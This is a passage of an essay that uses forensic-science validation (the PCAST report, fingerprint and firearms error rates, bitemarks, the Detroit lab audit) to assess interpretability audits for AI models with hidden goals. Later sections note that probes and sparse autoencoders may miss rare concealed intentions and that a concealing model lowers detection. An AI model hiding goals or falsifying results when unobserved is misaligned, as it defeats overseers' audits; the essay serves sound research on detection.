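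The Miami-Dade Police Department ran the other study and reported it in 2014. The department had not searched a large database for close lookalikes, so the different-source pairs should have been easier to exclude. The examiners still made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive examinations, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18.

The department's researchers thought that 35 of the 42 looked like clerical errors but could not be certain. Without those 35, the rate is 1 in 137 and the upper bound is 1 in 73, still about four times as high as the FBI's. PCAST reported both versions and held that researchers may not remove errors after the fact. It seems right to keep them in the headline figure, because a clerical error can also send someone to prison if the laboratory does not catch it. But these errors may have come from the study's answer forms rather than from anything examiners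 do at work, and the data can't show which.

PCAST judged fingerprint comparison valid on the basis of these two studies. It wanted jurors to hear both upper bounds, and to hear that the rate in real cases might be higher because the examiners knew they were being tested. The verdict was fairly generous, because the two studies' rates differ by a factor of 25 and so do not clearly show separate groups reaching similar conclusions.

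### Firearms and the closed set

Firearms examiners scored far better. In four studies that PCAST analysed, they gave 10,230 answers and wrongly linked ammunition to a gun twice.

In the largest of the four, each examiner received 15 questioned bullets and sample bullets from ten consecutively made gun barrels. Every questioned bullet came from one of the ten barrels. In this closed-set design, the right answer is always among the options, so an examiner can get full marks by assigning each bullet to whichever barrel looks closest. In a real case, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those examined, and the closest match is then wrong. Examiners can also work out that the set is closed without being told. Participants in one study could have guessed it from the answer sheet, and would have grown more confident as they kept finding good matches.

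The answers also depend on one another. If bullets A and B came from the same gun, bullet C must match both of them or neither, so each answer limits the possible answers to the remaining comparisons. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle.

A partly open test gave very different results. The Miami-Dade police asked 165 examiners to assign 15 samples to a set of guns, but two of the samples came from a gun that was not in the set. For those two, examiners gave 188 correct eliminations, 4 false identifications and 138 inconclusive answers. About 1 in 50 of the conclusive answers was wrong, against about 1 in 5,100 in the closed sets. Inconclusive answers rose from 0.2 percent to 42 percent once examiners could no longer count on the right gun being in the set. The guns and the examiners differed between studies,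 but only the design seems able to explain a hundredfold gap in error rates.

The military laboratory was dissatisfied with the existing studies and helped pay for a better one by the Ames Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. In that study, 218 examiners each made 15 separate comparisons using 25 new pistols of the same type, and the right gun was often absent. When the samples came from different guns, 1 in 66 conclusive answers was a false identification, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average error rate does not describe most examiners.

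PCAST considered this study well designed but found that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity, because there was only one such study and it had not been peer reviewed. The error rate lies between the two rates for fingerprint analysis, which passed, so accuracy did not decide the matter. The fingerprint studies also support PCAST's caution about relying on a single study, because the error rate in the FBI's study was 25 times lower than the one in Miami.

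Audit exercises can go wrong in the same way. If auditors know that a model has a hidden goal, they can name the most likely candidate and often be right. The exercise would not test what they would report about a model without a hidden goal, and it would overstate their ability to notice one in ordinary work, where nobody has told them to expect it.

### Bitemarks, shoes and hair

Bitemark comparison assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences. A 1984 paper put the chance of two bitemarks sharing the same measurements at less than one in six trillion, but it assumed without evidence that the measurements were independent. In 2010, other researchers scanned 344 dental casts and found 32 matches of five teeth, although the theory put the chance of finding any at less than one in a million. Skin also stretches and distorts, and experiments on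 pigs and human cadavers showed that the same teeth leave different marks.

The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies bitemark examiners, showed 38 of them photographs of 100 injuries. The examiners all agreed on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite in only four cases. In two other studies, certified examiners named a wrong biter about one time in six. PCAST thought bitemark analysis was unlikely to become a valid method and advised against spending much money on trying to make it one.

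In a letter to President Obama, the National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, called several of the critical studies badly designed and defended bitemark evidence as an important tool in child abuse cases. It argued that often only a few people had access to the child, and that comparison can rule out all but one of them. One of the studies with an error rate of about one in six had tested a similar situation. The error rate was that high even though each examiner chose between only two possible biters, and the real one was present in eight of the ten tests.

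PCAST examined the claim that footwear examiners can identify one particular shoe from the nicks and scratches that show in its print. It did not assess their ability to tell a shoe's make and size, which they can often do. According to the leading textbook, a single mark is enough to identify a shoe if an experienced examiner believes that it would not occur on another one. A mathematical model put the odds of two shoes sharing three such marks at 1 in 683 billion, but it relied on untested assumptions about how common the marks are and whether they are independent. PCAST found no study that had tested examiners' accuracy. In one paper on whether examiners agree with each other, the researchers had already marked the relevant features on the photographs, although finding those features is much of an examiner's work.

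The best evidence on microscopic hair comparison came from real cases. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that the bureau's examiners had called microscopically indistinguishable, and 9 of the 80 pairs came from different people. The Justice Department cited this study in 2016 but mentioned only the roughly 88 percent of associations that DNA had not contradicted.

### Objections and PCAST's reply

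The FBI published its comments on PCAST's report the day the report came out. The bureau agreed that forensic science must meet high standards, but objected that PCAST had created its own criteria without showing that scientists accept them, had applied them inconsistently, and had not explained how many studies it wanted. The prosecutors made similar complaints in more heated language.

PCAST drew up the six criteria itself, but they are ordinary in medicine, where the US drug regulator warns that changing the analysis after the fact compromises a trial. The FBI did not say which of the six it would drop. PCAST's finding on firearms had asked for more than one study, and its addendum to the report stated explicitly that there should be at least two (PCAST, 2017).

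The National District Attorneys Association's charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. PCAST did not hold the fingerprint studies to its own criteria. The FBI and a police department ran those studies, and both have a stake in the outcome. PCAST acknowledged this stake in the FBI's study and still passed the method. The prosecutors did not want fingerprint analysis to fail, but a strict reading of the criteria would probably have failed it in 2016.

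Both critics also accused PCAST of ignoring research. The prosecutors mentioned more than 40 firearms studies that the examiners' association had supplied. PCAST then asked the whole field for any well-designed studies it had missed. It received 26 replies citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the Justice Department, which had raised the objection, told PCAST it had no further studies to offer. Stephen Bunch, a pioneer of firearms testing, argued that some older designs could still be informative if properly analysed, and reworked his own 2003 study of eight FBI examiners as an example. He estimated an upper bound of 4.3 percent, about twice that of the Ames study.

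The prosecutors argued that all this was unnecessary because *Daubert* requires scientific validity only for science, not for the "technical" and "specialized" knowledge that Rule 702 also covers. In their view, PCAST had classified feature comparison as metrology, the science of measurement, just to bring it under the stricter test, and an examiner's experience could be a reliable enough basis for testimony by itself.

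PCAST answered that experience helps examiners carry out a valid method but cannot show that the method is valid. Some fingerprint specialists had compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients without firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires them to use reliable methods. None of the respondents had proposed another way to establish a subjective method's accuracy. The National Academies' 2025 guide for judges also finds it unclear what the alternative would be, and notes that having a second examiner repeat the work would mostly test consistency. The prosecutors may have a valid legal argument, since the Supreme Court has not settled which factors apply. But jurors need to know how often the examiner is wrong, whether the law treats the work as a science or a craft.

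The prosecutors also attacked PCAST's independence. Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and his working group included no forensic scientists. The addendum did not respond to this. The criticism is a fair reason to check PCAST's judgment calls, but it does not affect whether the missing studies exist. The most doubtful of those calls, on fingerprints, favored the prosecution.

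Fingerprint specialists on a federal standards committee worried that if only black-box studies counted, those studies might use up the money for research that could make the method objective. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed such tests. If a method had not passed, PCAST held that the field could stop offering testimony and work on an objective replacement, but could not keep testifying in the meantime without the tests.

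### The verdicts today

In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published its own review of bitemark analysis and concluded that the method lacks a sufficient scientific foundation. It found no adequate support for the assumption that each person's front teeth are unique, or that skin reliably records their pattern. The National Academies' guide describes bitemark and handwriting comparison as apparently "gradually receding in use", but covers them because lawyers still offer such evidence and people convicted on it will be challenging their convictions for years.

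The evidence for the validity of firearms analysis is stronger than it was in 2016. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory published a second large black-box study in 2023, with 173 examiners and false positive rates below 1 percent for both bullets and cartridge cases. The method now has the minimum of two studies that PCAST required. It is less clear whether it fully meets the criteria, because the same laboratory worked on both studies and the FBI uses the method in its own cases. Examiners also gave many inconclusive answers, and the error rate depends heavily on how one counts them.

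PCAST's central demand now appears in the official commentary on Rule 702. The advisory committee's note to the 2023 amendment, quoted in the National Academies' guide, advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate before admitting testimony based on it. The estimate should rest, where appropriate, on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. The note qualifies this advice with "where possible", so judges can still admit testimony based on a method that nobody has tested.

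## Why long use and expert agreement do not show that a method works

PCAST held that decades of casework, agreement among practitioners and professional certification cannot replace measurements of a method's accuracy. It accepted that experience is a good enough basis for some expert opinions, such as a surgeon's view of whether another surgeon acted properly during an operation. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is an empirical question, and an examiner can't answer it from experience if nobody has measured it.

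People learn from experience when they find out that they were wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a fingerprint examiner hardly ever learns for certain whether the print came from the suspect. A conviction doesn't settle the matter, since the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's report. So an examiner can work for twenty years, grow steadily more confident and keep making the same mistake.

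### One error in 11 million

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told a court that the bureau had "an error rate of one per every 11 million cases". The bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST pointed out that the witness had assumed every mistake had been discovered.

Suppose an agency makes *N* identifications, a share *e* of them are wrong, and each wrong one has a chance *d* of coming to light. Then

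known errors ≈ *N* × *e* × *d*

With 11 million identifications and one known error, *e* × *d* is about 1 in 11 million. The witness's figure is right only if *d* is 1, meaning that every mistake comes to light. If only one mistake in 10,000 comes to light, *e* is about 1 in 1,100 and the bureau made about 10,000 wrong identifications. Casework reveals only the product of *e* and *d*, so an agency whose work nobody rechecks will have a perfect record whatever its error rate.

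The FBI's own 2011 study found one false identification in 604 conclusive examinations of prints from different people. The witness's rate is a share of something else, so both rates could in principle be true. But for that to happen, either examiners would have to receive only about one pair of prints from different people for every 20,000 pairs from the same person, or colleagues would have to catch nearly all the mistakes.

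### Certificates and seniority

Professional societies, certification, accreditation, peer-reviewed articles and codes of ethics do not show that a method works either, and PCAST noted that pseudosciences have them too. In an Australian study that PCAST reviewed, 15 forensic dentists looked at pictures of six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed as bites. The dentists with more than 20 years' experience tended to disagree the most about whether a mark came from human teeth. Two dentists relied on experience to judge the same mark and disagreed. One was sure it was a bite because of a similar case earlier that year, while the other doubted it, having "never seen anything like that".

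In a 1999 study, 29 forensic dental experts and 80 other people, including dental students and members of the public, judged whether adults or children had made the bites in 50 court cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every group scored between 0.62 and 0.69. The researchers treated the court verdicts as correct, which is a shaky standard, but the experts' training evidently helped them very little in matching those verdicts.

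The law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell evaluated twenty years of fingerprint proficiency tests. They found surprisingly high rates of false identification and concluded that credentials and experience are often poor guides to skill. The National Academies' guide for judges cites their evaluation.

Accreditation covers a laboratory's procedures. PCAST quotes an estimate that at least 50 major American laboratories reported problems such as fraud, failed proficiency tests or destroyed evidence between 2005 and 2011, and that 28 of them were nationally accredited. A buyer of forensic services therefore can't treat accreditation as a measurement of a laboratory's reliability. The estimate doesn't show that accreditation is useless, though, because it leaves out how many laboratories without such problems were accredited.

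Some practitioners have argued instead that their methods work because every object is unique. In 2012 a researcher studied 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one runner over eight years, and found small differences between their prints. Objects do differ if one looks closely enough, but a court needs to know whether an examiner with a smudged print can pick out the right shoe. Similarly, an AI model with a hidden goal may have to represent it somewhere in its activations, but that does not show whether a particular probe can find it.

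### Hair, bullet lead and bitemarks

FBI examiners compared hairs under the microscope for decades before anyone systematically rechecked their casework. When the bureau's own scientists did so in 2002, mitochondrial DNA contradicted 9 of the 80 associations they rechecked. The examiners may have done nothing wrong in those nine cases, because two people's hairs can look alike. More practice at the microscope would not have revealed that these hairs came from different people.

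The true figure may be higher, because mitochondrial DNA can prove that two hairs came from different people but can't prove that the other 71 associations were right. It passes from mother to child, so maternal relatives share it, and unrelated people sometimes do too.

From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI used bullet-lead analysis to judge whether bullets from a crime scene came from the same box as a suspect's unused ammunition. It measured the elements in both and compared them. A National Research Council committee confirmed in 2004 that the method of measuring the elements was reliable, but the analysis failed because the bureau had too little data on how many other bullets shared a given composition. The committee found that one uniform batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, and that indistinguishable batches could turn up at other times and places.

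Only the FBI used the technique, so the experts who agreed on it all came from one laboratory. Shooter and Cooper's *A Template for Enhancing the Impact of the National Academy of Sciences' Reporting* says that its scientific basis first received this sort of scrutiny after William Tobin, a former FBI metallurgist, published his concerns about it. The FBI commissioned the review in 2002. It stopped using the technique a year after the committee reported, citing the cost of improvements and the inability of anyone to say what a match meant, but insisted that it still supported the scientific foundation. By then the technique had contributed to more than 2,500 convictions.

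This history is the most similar of the three to interpretability, where auditors also have exact measurements but seldom know how many harmless cases would produce the same results.

Bitemark examiners kept using their method long after an early experiment found high error rates. In that 1975 experiment, which PCAST describes, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in fresh pigskin to the teeth of 24 volunteers. They attributed 28 percent of the photographs to the wrong person when the photographs were taken immediately, 65 percent after an hour, and 84 percent after a day. In February 2016, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on bitemark identifications in criminal trials. Certified examiners had defended the method throughout. PCAST thought their support meant little, and practitioners would presumably endorse their own method whether or not it worked.

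### The Detroit firearms unit

In April 2008 a defence lawyer who had hired an independent expert gave the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, evidence of significant discrepancies in the Detroit police laboratory's firearms work. The discrepancies affected two homicide cases and several others, according to the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office's *Statement Regarding Detroit Police Firearm Evidence* (2008). In one murder case the laboratory had concluded that a recovered rifle fired all 42 casings, but the independent examination found that it had fired none of them.

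The state police then audited the firearms unit. An outside firm planned to re-examine 30 cases from each of the nine examiners, and the prosecutor added 33 more. Michigan State Police's *Detroit Police Department Firearms Unit Preliminary Audit Findings* (2008) reported serious inconsistencies, which include false and missed identifications, in 19 of roughly the first 200 cases. The final audit covered 283 cases and found an error rate above 10 percent, according to *Put scientists, not cops, in crime labs*, a newspaper article by the law professors Moran and Gross (2008). In several cases, the examiners had apparently assumed that the ammunition came from the defendant's gun without testing all of it.

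The unit had many of the outward signs of quality. Its examiners took proficiency tests from an outside company, but they took them as a group and submitted agreed answers. Its most senior examiner trained all the others, and the auditors found numerous errors in the most serious class in that examiner's own cases. Second signatures on reports often came from people who had worked on the original analysis. The unit handled about 1,800 cases a year, so a 10 percent error rate would have meant about 180 faulty ones annually. The prosecutor learned of the problem only through a defence lawyer with a private expert.

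The 10 percent figure from Detroit describes one badly run unit and can't serve as an error rate for firearms comparison. The unit failed 66 of the 101 accreditation criteria that applied to it, so an ordinary inspection would have caught it, which is a point in favour of accreditation. The auditors also used the same subjective method as the examiners they were checking. They counted faulty cases, each of which may contain many comparisons, and the prosecutor had hand-picked some of the cases.

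### How the errors came to light

DNA analysis revealed errors in microscopic hair comparison. It was a good test of the method because it did not rely on microscopy, scientists had validated it separately, it addressed the same question of whose hair this was, and it worked on hairs from old cases.

But DNA testing can't show which gun fired a bullet. A metallurgist discredited bullet-lead analysis by examining how factories make bullets, and a second examiner with no stake in the first one's answer exposed the errors at the Detroit laboratory. In all these cases, the correction depended on someone outside the usual circle of examiners or on a test that wasn't part of their routine work.

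### When plausible explanations came from random networks

Interpretability methods have also become popular by producing results that look right. Saliency maps, an early example, colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird is persuasive, but a tool that only traced outlines in the photograph would persuade people just as well.

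In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change. A second test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the weights and the training data.

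*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) has since softened this verdict by showing that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. This is real evidence in the method's favor, but the paper also concedes that in general nobody knows what the correct map is. Saliency researchers, like fingerprint examiners, therefore usually can't check their results against a known answer.

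Sparse autoencoders are a similar case. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A second language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the right words were marked in a passage. In many settings the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

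The random copies can't do anything useful, so the labels were probably describing the text. Some words and topics are rare regardless of what the network does with them, and a random network can preserve that pattern. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. An auditor with a "concealment" feature should at least check that it doesn't just detect the word "hide".

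In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze parts of it at random values, or let its feature directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against trained autoencoders than these scores suggest, because the least restricted version could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn.

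Their other experiment is stronger evidence because they knew the right answer. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a decent result. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the best found 43 percent. Dangerous intentions in a language model would presumably be among the rare features.

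The features also do not reproduce well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one test with 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared across the runs. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

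AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well different methods can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the benchmark had been unfair. They chose and labelled features using forum posts that users had already tagged by topic, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Autoencoders then came close to a standard fine-tuning method, but not to prompting.

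Sparse autoencoders performed better than their reputation suggested, provided that someone had labelled examples for choosing the features. People have tagged thousands of posts about baseball, but nobody has a comparable archive of passages in which a model was secretly pursuing its own goal. Autoencoders may still be useful for narrower tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which studies them as probing tools, mentions interpreting preference models and preventing unwanted behaviour as two tasks where they seemed to be the best available method.

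### How far the parallel holds

The forensic comparison is unfair to interpretability researchers in one respect, because they found these failures themselves and did so quickly. An influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders already included a comparison with a random one-layer model, which the method passed. In 2025, Heap and colleagues extended the check to much larger models, and the method did worse. Forensic examiners used bullet-lead analysis for about four decades before it received comparable scrutiny. Researchers can build a reputation by showing that a popular method fails, whereas a working examiner who does so may undermine the cases from their whole career. Researchers can also randomise a network easily, but fingerprint examiners have no equivalent control because they cannot randomise a suspect's fingers.

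However, fast correction doesn't help a person who relies on a finding before it is corrected, and peer review doesn't guarantee much in the meantime. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two credible, peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, and that their methods had prevented a direct comparison.

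A randomisation check is also a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges while recommending such checks. A method that correctly finds nothing when there is nothing to find may still misread a real signal. The paper's title recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

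### Looking for an equivalent of DNA

Later behaviour is the obvious candidate for an independent check on claims about a model's goals, as DNA testing was for hair comparisons. If a developer clears a model and it then sabotages a project, the clearing finding was wrong. But the arithmetic of the 11 million cases applies here too, because only failures that somebody notices are counted. A model that is good at concealment makes *d* small in the cases where *e* matters most.

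A second interpretability tool is a weaker check than it appears. A probe and an autoencoder read the same activations, so the same harmless text can mislead both. Their agreement could add about as little evidence as a second examiner's signature did at the Detroit crime lab. Training records are better evidence if someone trained the behaviour into the model deliberately, which is why researchers build models whose behaviour is known in advance. Those records are much weaker evidence about a goal that emerged unintentionally.

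A complete account of the model's computation would be the closest equivalent to DNA evidence. Researchers have produced something like this for tiny networks that do arithmetic, but no one has done it for a large language model. With the tiny networks, researchers can compare the account with the network's answer to every possible input.

A hair examiner's question has one right answer, because each hair comes from one person even if no one can tell which, but an auditor's question about a model's goal may not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations of a network can fit the same measurements equally well, and "the model's goal" may be one of these explanations. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, such as that the model will falsify a test result when it believes nobody will check. People can then test this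 claim, as long as the model can't tell that they are looking.

Developers can prepare for such a method before it exists. The FBI's scientists could recheck old hair comparisons only because the hairs still existed. If developers keep each audited model's weights, along with the transcripts and the exact probe or autoencoder behind every finding, someone with a better method can later count how many findings were wrong.

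## Error rates and what a positive or negative result is worth

A test can go wrong by missing a property that is there or by reporting one that is not. Statisticians sort results into four groups to keep the two mistakes apart:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Property absent | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

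Each of the two basic rates uses only one row:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 people. Of the 51 who have the condition, the test detects 44, so its sensitivity is 86 percent and its miss rate, which is 1 minus the sensitivity, is 14 percent. Of the 169 who don't have it, the test wrongly flags one, so its false positive rate is 0.6 percent.

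A likelihood ratio combines the two rates. It is the number of times more often a result turns up when the property is present than when it is absent:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / false positive rate

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate)

In the FDA's example these are about 146 and 0.14. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. For example, a probe that flagged 90 percent of deceptive models would be worthless if it also flagged 90 percent of honest ones.

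PCAST set no maximum error rate in its criteria, but it wrote in a statistical appendix that the false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent, and perhaps well below, for important judgments about a sample's source. It also warned against tests with very low sensitivity. Suppose a method recognises only 2 percent of true matches and wrongly declares a match in 1 percent of other pairs. A declared match is then only twice as likely for a true match as for another pair (a likelihood ratio of 2), even if an examiner argues that the method seldom works but did work this time.

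### What a clean record proves

A study without errors still leaves a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate, such as 3.0 percent after 100 independent tests or 26 percent after ten. For *n* tests, the bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A method with a true error rate of 3 percent would make no errors in 100 tests about one time in 20, so an error-free record of that length can't rule out a 3 percent error rate. When a larger study of *n* tests finds no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is close to 3/*n*. Getting that bound below 1 percent takes 299 tests without an error.

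If a study finds errors, the bound is the true error rate at which a study of that size would find that many or fewer only 5 percent of the time. PCAST listed four of the methods statisticians use to calculate it and considered any of them acceptable. For a study with no errors in 100 tests, the four methods give bounds between 1.9 and 3.2 percent.

The danger in relying on measured rates is that the true false positive rate may be higher and the true sensitivity lower. An auditor who clears a system should therefore report the highest plausible miss rate along with the measured one.

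The bound accounts only for chance. As the FDA points out, adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias, such as the bias from leaving out the cases that are hardest to diagnose. Testing a detector on known-answer models whose hidden goals are easy to detect would introduce the same kind of bias and make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Missing data can also distort the result. The National Academies' guide cites Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry, who found that forensic studies had lost so many participants and answers that nobody could work out the true error rates. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) criticizes the design and analysis of studies throughout the firearms literature.

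### Twenty-two errors and 735 inconclusives

In the first Ames Laboratory study of firearms examiners, 2,178 of the comparisons involved samples from different guns. The examiners correctly eliminated the gun in 1,421 of them, wrongly identified it in 22, and called 735 inconclusive. The false positive rate depends on what one does with the 735:

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
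|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

(The National Academies' guide prints the total as 2,158, but the three counts add up to PCAST's 2,178.)

PCAST excluded inconclusive results when calculating false positive rates because prosecutors normally present conclusive ones. It gave the hypothetical example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Reporting a false positive rate of 1 percent would be misleading, since every conclusive result was wrong.

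A 2005 FBI study shows how much the estimated error rate can depend on whether inconclusive answers are counted. Examiners made 704 comparisons between ammunition from different pistols and declared no false matches, but they called 97 percent of the comparisons inconclusive. The upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.4 percent if all 704 comparisons were counted, and 15 percent if only the 18 conclusive ones were. Both bounds are too low because the comparisons were not independent.

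*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that researchers nearly always count inconclusives as correct, and suggests that high error rates in ballistics were part of the reason. A better argument for doing so comes from *Blind testing in firearms*, which compares an inconclusive to the detection limit in toxicology, below which a laboratory can't measure a substance. A damaged bullet may carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and forcing examiners to choose would only produce more wrong answers. The paper also accepts that an inconclusive can be a sign of error if the study's designers intended the samples to have a definite answer.

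Critics who count inconclusives as errors point out that researchers usually choose test samples with enough information for a correct exclusion, which isn't true of crime-scene evidence. Examiners who know they are being tested can also protect their score by answering "inconclusive". *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites the psychologist Nicholas Scurich's view that an inconclusive is not "a pass", and adds that calling an elimination inconclusive can artificially lower the false negative rate.

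A 1995 review quoted in the National Academies' guide reported that laboratories' wrong identifications in firearms proficiency tests had fallen from 3 to 1.4 percent since an earlier round, while inconclusive answers had risen from 5 to 10 percent. The lower error rate can't show whether examiners had become better at comparing bullets or just reached a conclusion less often.

The second Ames study is open to the same doubt. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports false positive rates of 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. But *A call for open science in forensics* objects that examiners called well over 40 percent of the comparisons inconclusive. Examiners decide for themselves what counts as inconclusive, so a cautious examiner can look more accurate than a less cautious one who is just as good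 at telling guns apart.

PCAST's preferred calculation discards unclear results, which the FDA considers inappropriate. As one option, the FDA suggests reporting two sets of rates, one counting unclear results as positive and the other counting them as negative. For the Ames study, the false positive rates would be 34.8 and 1.0 percent, respectively. The National Academies' guide says that the FDA "directs" researchers to do this, but the FDA's guidance isn't binding, and the agency warns that the approach may not suit every study.

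Giving each of the examiner's three possible answers its own likelihood ratio resolves much of the dispute, because nobody then has to decide whether an inconclusive is a mistake. The ratio for an identification is the share of same-gun pairs that examiners identify divided by the share of different-gun pairs that they identify, with inconclusives included in both totals. In PCAST's extreme example, the 1 percent rate would not mislead a jury that also heard how few true matches the method finds.

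An inconclusive result can also be evidence. In the Ames study, examiners judged 34 percent of the different-gun pairs inconclusive. If they judged, say, 5 percent of same-gun pairs inconclusive, that result would be nearly seven times as common when the guns differ, so it would favour the defendant. The National Academies' guide cites a 2024 paper in which Andrew Smith and Gary Wells argue that inconclusive reports conceal evidence of innocence.

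An auditor can create the same problem by labelling middling detector scores "unclear". Suppose a detector is tested on 100 models with hidden goals, and it flags 60, clears 10 and leaves 30 unclear. Its sensitivity is 86 percent if the auditor leaves out the unclear results, but a developer who releases the unclear models will catch only 60 percent. A developer who investigates them all thoroughly could catch up to 90 percent. The right calculation depends on what people do with unclear results, and readers can choose the one that fits their case only if the auditor publishes all three counts.

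### The transposed conditional

Even a perfectly measured false positive rate does not give the probability that a positive result is wrong. Confusing the two is called the fallacy of the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. In a pack of cards, the chance that a heart is a queen is 1 in 13, but the chance that a queen is a heart is 1 in 4.

In an example from the National Academies' guide, police find type A-positive blood at a crime scene, and the suspect has that type, as do 30 percent of people. An innocent person has a 30 percent chance of matching, but this is not the chance that someone who matches is innocent. In a population of a million, about 300,000 people match, and nearly all of them are innocent.

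The mistake is harder to notice when the probabilities are small. If one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, about 300 people in a country of 300 million have it. A match alone therefore doesn't mean that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the Supreme Court noted that a prosecutor and the government's DNA expert had both made this mistake in front of the jury.

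Bayes' theorem shows how to get from one probability to the other:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). According to PCAST, some statisticians might start with 1-to-1 odds of a common source if police compare the evidence with a single suspect, and 1-to-100,000 odds if police find the suspect by searching a database of 100,000 people. A match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 then raises the probability of a common source to 99.9 percent in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

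PCAST thought this would be difficult to use in court because jurors may disagree about the starting odds and may not understand how much they matter. Some commentators would rather give jurors the measured rates and let them weigh the evidence themselves. Jurors who hear that a test has a false positive rate of 1 in 100, and that two witnesses saw the defendant 1,000 miles from the crime, can conclude that the match is probably false.

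Specialists also make statistical mistakes. PCAST wrote that the true error rate has a less than 5 percent probability of being above the confidence bound. The calculation actually gives the chance of seeing so few errors in a study if the true rate were at the bound. Deriving the probability PCAST described also requires assuming how probable different error rates were before the study. Guyll and colleagues published error rates and probabilities for firearms examiners in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. Critics cited in the National Academies' guide say a serious statistical error greatly inflated the study's claims about how probable it is that a cartridge case came from a particular gun.

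### A hypothetical audit

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 2 percent of models have a hidden goal, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. If auditors use it on 1,000 models, they can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No hidden goal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
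| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal is 16/65, or about 25 percent. For an unflagged model, it is 4/935, or about 0.4 percent.

Three out of four flags are false alarms, but a flag still makes a hidden goal about twelve times as likely as before and would justify an expensive investigation. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the detector's usefulness, because the detector is right about 95 percent of the models, while an auditor who declared every model clean without testing any would be right about 98 percent.

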